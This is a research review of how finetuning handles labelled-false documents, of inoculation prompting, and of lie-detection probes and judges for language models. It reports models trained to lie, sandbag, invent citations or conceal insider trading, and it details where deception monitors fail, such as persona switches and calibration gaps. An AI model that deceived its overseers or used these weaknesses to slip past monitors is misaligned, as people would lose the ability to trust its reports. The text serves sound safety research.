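Labels other than "false" also fail to stop a model from believing a claim. Mayne and colleagues tested four, including one that presents the claims as fiction and one that gives them a 3% probability of being true. With each label, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's belief in the claims rose from 12.0% to above 97%.

Yet models know that Harry Potter is fictional, and they learned that from text too. One reader took this as evidence that the effect does not occur in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge and varied collection of text. The researchers replied that many documents plainly describe Harry Potter as a series of books and films, so a model needn't rely on labels around the story. In an unpublished test, they trained models on an equal mix of documents that asserted a claim and documents that denied it within the same sentence.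 Belief in the more egregious claims ended near zero. Another commenter pointed out that in pretraining, a model must also predict true text about the same subject, which penalises it for storing a falsehood without its context.

Retracted scientific papers offer a natural test because publishers often leave the text intact and add a notice at the top. In rough early checks by Mayne and colleagues, models sometimes repeated a retracted paper's findings when asked about its subject, even though they identified the paper as retracted when asked about it directly. This is consistent with the notice having no effect on what the models learned from the text. But the training data may also have included copies from before the retraction, or articles about the paper, so the researchers didn't treat these cases as clean evidence.

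A model can also treat a claim as fiction when it isn't labelled that way. One of the researchers trained Kimi K2.5 on documents in which an earthquake destroyed San Francisco in 2023. The model often recalled the earthquake in its reasoning, then dismissed it as the plot of the film *San Andreas*. The researcher suspects, with low confidence, that a model needs an existing story to connect a claim to, and that a bare denial doesn't provide one. The training may also have been too weak, since the researcher now thinks the learning rate was too low.

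A reader's informal follow-up at first seemed to support this idea, but the reader later agreed with a critic that the result came largely from differences in phrasing. The follow-up tested only one claim. The sentence "The document below is false" had little effect on belief, while belief fell significantly when the label attributed the document to a known fiction author or had a credible expert reject the claim. But any mention of athletics or medals in the label seemed to affect belief, so the model had probably learned to disbelieve that particular claim rather than to pay attention to labels in general.

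Other researchers have found a way to store content as fiction without labelling the documents. They trained a separate module to edit the weight changes that a document causes, then applied it to new documents. Models trained through this module identified the content as fictional about 91% of the time, compared with about 9% for models trained in the ordinary way on documents labelled as fiction. The weights can evidently record that content is fictional, although training on labelled text rarely has this effect.

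The failure might still depend on how Mayne and colleagues trained their models. They used LoRA, which trains a set of added weights, and varying the number of these weights made no difference up to the largest number they tried. They did not train all of the model's weights or spread the documents through pretraining. They suspect that models have been trained on too few documents annotated this way to learn what the annotations imply about the world. A small attempt to teach models this gave mixed or negative results.

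### Earlier work on reliable sources

Some earlier work had suggested that models can learn how much to trust a source. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, gave famous people random aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and trained Pythia-2.8B in two stages:

1. The model saw definitions linking aliases to people, each beginning with one of two meaningless strings, and separate questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers ("What did xyz do?" "Queen"), and definitions with the unreliable tag never did.
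2. The model saw definitions of new aliases with both tags, but no questions about them.

After the second stage, the model answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. Nothing in that stage rewarded this, so the first stage must have changed how much the model absorbed from each source. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it grew with model size. It disappeared when the tags in the first stage were right only half the time. When they were right 95% of the time, the tag influenced the model more than whether a definition agreed with the answers.

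One result doesn't fit this account well. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable one, and they could not explain why. They also trained a linear probe to predict, from the model's activations on questions about an alias, which tag its definition had carried. The probe failed with the usual word order. The tag therefore seems to affect how much of the definition the model learns, and the model probably doesn't store a record of the source to use later.

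A further test omitted the first stage and used "is" and "is not" in place of the tags. The model did better with "is" definitions than with "is not" definitions when asked whom an alias stood for, but not when asked for details such as the person's country. Even negation inside the sentence had only a partial effect in this much smaller model.

These tags had no inherent meaning, but the model had seen about 2,000 cases in which they predicted whether other text would agree. Mayne and colleagues' warnings have a clear meaning, but their models had no comparable training in what such warnings imply. Sutradhar and Roger's models, trained on thousands of facts, did learn to treat whatever a tag contained as true. But the tag was less effective around longer texts. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B believed the facts without naming the source at a rate of 0.77, which fell to about 0.4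 when Sutradhar and Roger rewrote the facts as news articles or policy documents.

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that models learn during pretraining to separate truth from falsehood by representing what kind of source is writing, such as a public health agency or a conspiracy website. In an artificial arithmetic setting, models extended a source's truthfulness to new operations only if the truthful sources had enough in common to form a recognisable type. Mayne and colleagues conclude from their own results that any such mechanism is either narrow or weaker than one might expect.

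Evidence from synthetic document finetuning (SDF) suggests the same. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none, and this made no clear difference to what models believed. Training a model beforehand on 40,000 paraphrases of an article explaining SDF did not stop it from believing the documents either.

### Warnings about bad behaviour and inoculation prompting

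Mayne and colleagues also trained models on conversations in which an assistant behaves badly, each beginning with a warning not to respond like this. Qwen3-30B-A3B adopted the behaviour at rates comparable to training without the warning, especially on questions similar to the training conversations, but not all models did. *We should study the analogy between inoculation prompting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the rates between those from training on unlabelled bad conversations and those from training on good ones, so the warning may have helped somewhat.

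According to the post, this is puzzling because a well-established technique, inoculation prompting, depends on such labels affecting what models learn. Developers add an instruction to the training prompts that explicitly requests an unwanted behaviour, such as hard-coding the answers to a programming test. When they leave the instruction out after training, the model misbehaves less than it would have if trained without it (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025, *Inoculation Prompting*). This shouldn't work if the text around an example had no effect on training.

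One of the *Negation Neglect* researchers suggested that inoculation prompting limits how far training spreads, for instance from insecure code to malicious opinions, whereas negation neglect concerns the claim or behaviour in the training text itself. On this view, a model trained on insecure code with an inoculation prompt should still become better at writing insecure code. The researcher did not know whether it does, and thought this would be hard to measure.

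Other results support part of this reply, since models do learn what the prompt was meant to keep out. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate paper by Tan and colleagues with the same main title, reports that inoculated models rarely show the bad behaviour by default but readily show it when told "You are evil". Even "You write secure code" brought some of it back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, likewise reports that prompts similar in form to the inoculation prompt can trigger the behaviour even if they mean the opposite. The problem was smaller, but did not disappear, when models trained on their own outputs or on examples with written reasoning.

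*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a special "quarantine" token in place of an ordinary instruction. Including the token in a prompt raised misalignment from 0.21 to 0.51 on questions like those in training, and the model often still behaved badly when the instruction containing the token was negated. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts were best at reviving a suppressed behaviour when they put the model into an internal state close to its state during training. Similarity in wording or meaning predicted this less well.

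The models in these studies thus seem to use the label mainly as a cue for when to show the behaviour, and much less as a statement about it. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* found that fixed, arbitrary training prompts can also keep learned traits from appearing elsewhere, and that varying the wording of inoculation prompts weakens this effect.

A trained behaviour sometimes stays tied to the system prompt used in training, which the researcher's reply doesn't explain. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 120 finetuned models, some of them trained to mention goblins. With some training prompts, the models mentioned goblins only in conversations that had the same prompt, while with others, such as "You are a helpful assistant", the behaviour spread to other conversations. The further a prompt moved the model's activations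 from their default state before training, the more the behaviour stayed with that prompt (a correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B).

If facts follow the same pattern, warnings may fail to confine a false claim to its context because they change the model's state too little. One could test this by moving the warning about Sheeran into a system prompt very different from the default, then asking the model who won the race with and without that prompt.

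## What the distinction means for detecting lies

When a model says that it has not tampered with a test, its developers may have no independent way to check. They would like to compare the statement with what the model treats as true. But this comparison will miss a false statement if training has led the model to treat it as true, as training on documents labelled false did in *Negation Neglect*. It can also wrongly flag a statement as a lie when the model was only writing a story.

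### When a false sentence is a lie

The traditional definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), is that a person lies if she tells somebody something she believes to be false and intends him to believe it. Some philosophers drop the intention to deceive, because a witness who gives false testimony out of fear of the defendant seems to lie even if she expects nobody to believe her. Others add that the speaker must assert the statement, for instance by implicitly vouching for its truth. Experiments suggest that people also look for an assertion when they decide whether somebody lied, but don't always require an intention to deceive. Here, lying means asserting what one believes to be false, usually in order to deceive.

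Suppose a bridge has a dangerous crack, and five people produce the sentence "The bridge is safe".

| Who produces the sentence | Believes it is false? | Asserts it? | Lies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An actor who has read about the crack and speaks the line on stage | Yes | No | No |
| A reporter who knows of the crack and quotes the minister | Yes | No, only that the minister said it | No |
| A novelist who knows of the crack and writes a story on request | Yes | No | No |
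| An inspector who misread a gauge | No | Yes | No |
| An engineer who has seen the crack and reassures the mayor | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A detector that registered only that the sentence is false would flag all five people. If it also registered what each of them believed, it would clear the inspector but still flag the actor, the reporter and the novelist along with the engineer. A detector that registered only who was asserting the sentence could not tell the inspector from the engineer. To flag only the engineer, a detector needs to register both whether the speaker is asserting the sentence and whether the speaker believes it.

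A lie can be true by accident. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his guards that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is false, but the comrade turns out to be there. People can also mislead without lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Mary, whose boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino that week. She truthfully replies that Valentino has been ill for two weeks, but she had a date with him the night before. A detector that looks for statements the speaker believes to be false would not catch her.

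### An early detector and its false alarms

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained the small neural network that Levinstein and Herrmann later found to fail on negated sentences. They expected a model to represent truth because this helps it predict text, as Ravfogel and colleagues also argue. They collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, trained the network on five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, its average accuracy was 71% for the model OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA-2-7b. Asking OPT directly, with a few solved examples, gave about 54%.

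The detector did worse on 245 sentences that OPT had written. Its accuracy was at most 64%, and it classed about 70% of the sentences as true, although fewer than half were. Azaria and Mitchell suspected that it might class any plausible sentence as true. Raising the score required for "true" from 0.5 to about 0.88 improved accuracy to 71%.

Despite the paper's title, OPT's false sentences were probably closer to slips of the tongue than to lies. Azaria and Mitchell themselves explain how a model can write a falsehood and only afterwards represent it as false. The model chooses one word at a time, so it may begin with "Pluto is the smallest", because Pluto was once the smallest planet, and then have no likely way to finish the sentence truthfully.

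Other researchers compared probes with models' own answers and distinguished three ways in which the two can disagree:

- In confabulation, the model answers confidently although the probe's reading is uncertain.
- In deception, the answer and the probe are both confident, and they contradict each other.
- In heterogeneity, the probe is more reliable on some questions and the answers are more reliable on others.

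If a model gives "no" a probability of 0.9 and a probe gives "yes" 0.55, the model may be overconfident. If the probe gives "yes" 0.95, deception becomes a possible explanation, but the probe may also be wrong. Across several models and datasets, either the model's answer or the probe was uncertain in most disagreements. So a probe that is more accurate than the model's answers doesn't show that the model is hiding what it knows.

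### Probes trained on instructions to deceive

A truth probe learns from sentences that differ in content. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research instead paired each factual statement with two system prompts, one asking the model to be honest and one asking it to deceive. They cut the last five words from each statement and trained a linear probe on the activations at the last five remaining tokens. Because the remaining text of the statement is the same under both prompts, the probe has to detect some effect of the instruction rather than whether the statement is true.

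*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trained several kinds of probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested them in situations unlike the training data. In one, the model conceals insider trading, and in another it deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). The logistic regression probes worked best.

The probe reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive responses, with false alarms on 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and matched this figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The method as described averages the probe's scores over each response and sets the threshold so that 1% of ordinary responses exceed it, but the code pooled the scores of all tokens from all responses. When they set the threshold as described,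 detection on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

A probe with a 1% false-alarm rate can also raise mostly false alarms when lies are rare. If 100 of 100,000 responses are lies, a probe that catches 96% of them finds 96 lies and raises 999 false alarms, so about 9% of its alarms are correct. If it catches 73.2%, about 7% are correct.

The false alarms follow a pattern. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a baseline probe of this kind that flagged many harmless responses in which a model was writing fiction. In the bridge example, it would have flagged the novelist as deceptive. The paper also describes scenarios in which the model speaks for a company and has a reason to lie. It suggests that the baseline probe may treat true statements as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. A probe trained on instructions to tell outright lies did much better on these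 scenarios, perhaps because it responded more to whether the statement was correct.

*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists other features that probes have relied on instead of lying itself: negation, the probability of the text, deception-themed scenarios, and style. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested truth, deception and lie probes on personas that hold false views, and found that the probes often failed on these personas and responded to concepts that merely accompanied lying.

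### What changes when a model is told to answer falsely

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked models to label factual statements "True" or "False" under three prompts. One told the model to be honest and assess the statement correctly, one told it to be dishonest and assess it incorrectly, and one gave neither instruction. Models differed in how far they complied with the dishonest prompt. Under it, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on plain statements fell from 97% to 10%, but Mistral-7B still labelled 92% correctly.

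Long and colleagues then trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using the activation at the last token before the answer. The probes could predict which label the model was supposed to give under all three prompts, and were most accurate around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. They suggest that the model preserves the facts and reverses the answer in later layers.

The probes' success can't establish whether they detect a statement's truth or the answer the model is about to give. In a model that reverses almost every answer, true statements nearly always go with the answer "False", so a probe could succeed by detecting either one. Testing a probe trained under the honest prompt on the deceptive prompt would help to separate them. Its classifications would stay the same if it detected the statement's truth and flip if it detected the coming answer.

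Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Llama's features under the honest and neutral prompts were very similar (cosine similarity above 0.95). Under the deceptive prompt, they diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16. One feature at layer 16 was active almost exclusively under the honest prompt.

These features could be useful warning signs, but they may represent words such as "dishonest" and "incorrectly" in the prompt rather than an act of lying. The researchers did not test whether changing activations would change the answers. The person who wrote the deceptive prompt asked for wrong answers and so was not deceived by them. In this respect, the model was more like an actor playing a part than someone lying to mislead another person.

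### Why real deception is hard to label

To test a detector, researchers need responses they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that such responses do not yet exist for strategic deception, the most worrying kind. In strategic deception, a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something.

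Much misleading behaviour can be explained without an intent to deceive. A stick insect fools predators without trying to, while a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may be reacting to the name without trying to make her believe anything. To tell whether a model is reacting to a cue or trying to influence what the listener believes, researchers have to change the situation, for instance by making the listener openly sceptical, and see whether its behaviour adapts sensibly.

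Role-play makes lies even harder to label. In one scenario from the honesty benchmark MASK, the model is a secret service agent who must tell the President whether the documents in a secure facility are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured him that they were, but it also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written prompts like these, it very often named AI safety researchers. The insider-trading test has the same weakness, because the model plays a trading bot called Alpha and may be either deceiving its boss or writing a character who does.

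In another test, a user says that a correct answer will help him build a biological weapon and that the model must reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave the wrong letter and then wrote that it was trying to disrupt his plan. This seems to have been an attempt to refuse within the required format rather than a lie told to prevent harm, since a liar would be unlikely to reveal the deception.

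A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have this effect, and after the MASK prompts, telling Gemini that it could stop role-playing almost always made it return to its own identity. Researchers often label a statement a lie because the model contradicted it in another conversation. If the Qwen prompt really changed Gemini's belief about itself, this method would wrongly label "I am Qwen" a lie when it was an honest mistake.

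Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems. One is to look for any statement the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive, but it is then unclear how a detector should handle fiction. It could count everything a model says in a role as false, even when the character is telling the truth, or treat fiction as neither true nor false. Another is to take labels from the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, when it openly plans to deceive. This gives clear cases, but a detector tested only on them might work only when the model writes out its plan to deceive.

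*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes can also catch deception a model never puts into words. Its labels depend less on motives. A judge model decides whether an answer asserts anything that a knowledgeable reader in the assistant's position would consider false. The judge treats the conversation as a complete record of what the assistant saw and did, so claiming to have run a test that doesn't appear there counts as a fabrication. The rubric takes force into account because it applies to what the answer asserts. But it relies on what a knowledgeable reader would believe, not what the model believes, so an honest mistake can get the same label as a lie.

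### Did the test models believe otherwise?

Many tests of lie detectors use model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to behave badly. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes that the sky is another colour. Training might instead have made it believe the claim or give the answer as a reflex. They also require the model to know that its statement is false during the conversation in which it makes the statement, since a belief that appears only in other contexts may leave nothing for a detector to find.

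A survey of seven families of publicly available model organisms found limited evidence of such beliefs. For three families, the makers had checked only that the model behaved as intended. The makers of one set of sandbagging models wrote that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". In another family, models give hints about a secret word that never appears in their training data. These models may represent the word, or they may only have learned which hints to give.

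The best evidence came from models trained to assume that the user has a particular gender while denying that they know it. But even one of these models, trained to assume that the user was female, assumed a male user in 23% of Cooney and colleagues' new tests.

Asking the models directly doesn't solve the problem. Researchers built many model organisms on Llama 3.3 70B, and the ordinary version of that model confessed to each of four hidden behaviours it was never trained to have on 17.5% to 20% of questions. Two newer Qwen models falsely confessed on at most 2.5%.

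### Thirteen models with verified beliefs

Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models, based on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, each with one of seven hidden behaviours. Two of the behaviours involve assuming the user's gender, and a third is deliberately getting mathematics questions wrong when they are in English. In the other four, the model promotes itself, invents academic citations about AI safety, steers users away from harming animals, or praises the work of anyone who seems to be an Anthropic researcher. The two base models and seven behaviours give 14 possible combinations, but one would not lie consistently enough to use.

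The training had four main steps:

1. The researchers wrote a system prompt that described the behaviour and told the model to reason about it openly but deny it when asked.
2. Claude 4.7 Opus generated about 2,000 questions, some of which should bring out the behaviour and some of which should not.
3. The base model answered them with the system prompt in place, and GPT-5.5 made small corrections.
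4. The researchers removed the prompt and trained the model on the resulting reasoning and answers.

If a user asks one of the gender models "Am I male or female?", the model reasons that it knows the answer and should deny knowing it, then replies that it has no information. The user asks sincerely and may rely on the reply, so the reply is more plausibly an assertion than a line in an invented scenario is.

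The researchers discarded responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. They had trained the models to write such reasoning, so it might not reflect what a model computes. They therefore also checked whether the belief affected new tasks. For example, a model that believes the user is female should use the feminine form when translating "I was very pleased" into French. The models based on Qwen 3.5 used their trained belief about gender in 60% of such cases, and those based on Qwen 3.6 in 78%. The models that deliberately underperform in mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new questions.

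#### Four detectors

Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors on these models and on prompted lies. For the prompted lies, they gave 31 open models trivia questions along with one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty or one of 64 that encouraged lying. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly without such a prompt.

The Apollo probe follows Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. For the Did-You-Lie probe, the model is asked whether it lied in its last message, and the probe reads the activation where the model answers yes or no. The probe is trained on conversations in which a model is honest, lies and then confesses, or lies and keeps denying it. The unrelated-questions classifier, a method by Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues, uses only the log probabilities (logprobs) the model gives to each answer on 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie. The chain-of-thought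 judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the reasoning and the answer but not the system prompt, and flags a lie if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.

The main measure is

balanced accuracy = (share of lies flagged + share of honest responses cleared) / 2

so a detector that never raises an alarm scores 0.5.

All four detectors tended to do better on prompted lies in more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The judge's scores varied most clearly with whether the model reasoned in writing before answering. It scored 0.98 on GLM-5.1, but only 0.52 to 0.60 on Llama 3.3 and three older Gemma models, which do not. The judge may therefore do better on more capable models partly because it has more text to read.

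On the trained models, the other three detectors did much worse. The table gives medians, except for the judge's figures for prompted lies, which come from the two Qwen models before training. The ranking score is the chance that a detector scores a random lie higher than a random honest response.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained models | Ranking score, prompted lies | Ranking score, trained models |
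|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Chain-of-thought judge | 0.95 and 0.97 | 0.82 | – | – |

The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy is almost at chance, but its ranking score shows that it still tends to score lies higher than honest responses. A threshold set on ordinary text no longer separates them. For example, a probe that flagged 5% of lies and 1% of honest responses would have a balanced accuracy of 0.52. Some of the loss is therefore a calibration problem, although the lower ranking scores show that the signal also weakened.

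To test whether the training was responsible, Cooney and colleagues gave the system prompt about the user's gender to a Qwen model without that training. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier again scored about 0.5, so they failed on this kind of lie even without the training. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, so the training does seem to have caused its decline.

Cooney and colleagues kept only responses in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief, then tested a judge that reads the reasoning. The judge's score of 0.82 therefore shows that a judge can often catch lies when the evidence is written down. It doesn't measure how well one would do on a model that hides its reasoning or lies without writing out any reasoning.

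This difficulty is hard to avoid because proving that a test model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build tests from lies that some method already exposes. The 13 models also come from two closely related base models, and nobody trained them to evade the detectors. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors might contribute to a wider investigation but cannot support a claim such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a harmful goal".

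### Three failures and what a detector could claim

An incorrect verdict can have several causes, and each limits what a detector can legitimately claim.

A probe may respond to plausibility. It would then miss the engineer's lie that the bridge is safe, because bridges usually are, and flag a surprising truth. Azaria and Mitchell's results on OPT's own sentences fit this pattern. A flag from such a probe would show only that a statement is unusual for the model in that context. To rule this out, researchers need to test the probe on unlikely truths and familiar falsehoods. If it is a deception probe, they also need to test it on honest conversations about deception.

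A lie detector may stay silent about a false statement because the model's belief has changed. If synthetic documents have convinced a model that an unsafe bridge is safe, the detector is right not to flag the model for saying so, because the model is mistaken rather than lying. The detector's silence could support the conclusion that the statement matches what the model treats as true in this conversation, but not that the statement is true or that the model would treat it the same way elsewhere. Outside evidence about the bridge would reveal the error, and comparing the model with an earlier version might reveal the change in belief. If the model has learned the answer only as an automatic response, there may be no contrary belief for a detector to find.

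A lie detector can also raise a false alarm when the model never asserted the statement. If a user asked for a story, a truth probe can correctly indicate that the model represents a line in it as false, but calling the line a lie requires separate evidence that the model asserted it. Some of that evidence is in the conversation, such as what the user requested and whether anyone is likely to rely on the answer. Ending the role-play and asking again may also help, especially since truth readings can shift with a persona. Reading the router might eventually help too, if the router also governs a model's own claims.

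Switching personas could also defeat a detector that handled both belief and force. *The Geometry of Lies* mentions that a model which knows an answer might switch to a persona that does not. That persona would then sincerely say something false, deceiving the user although no persona has lied. Checking the statement against the current persona's beliefs would not reveal the deception, so a detector would have to detect the switch itself.
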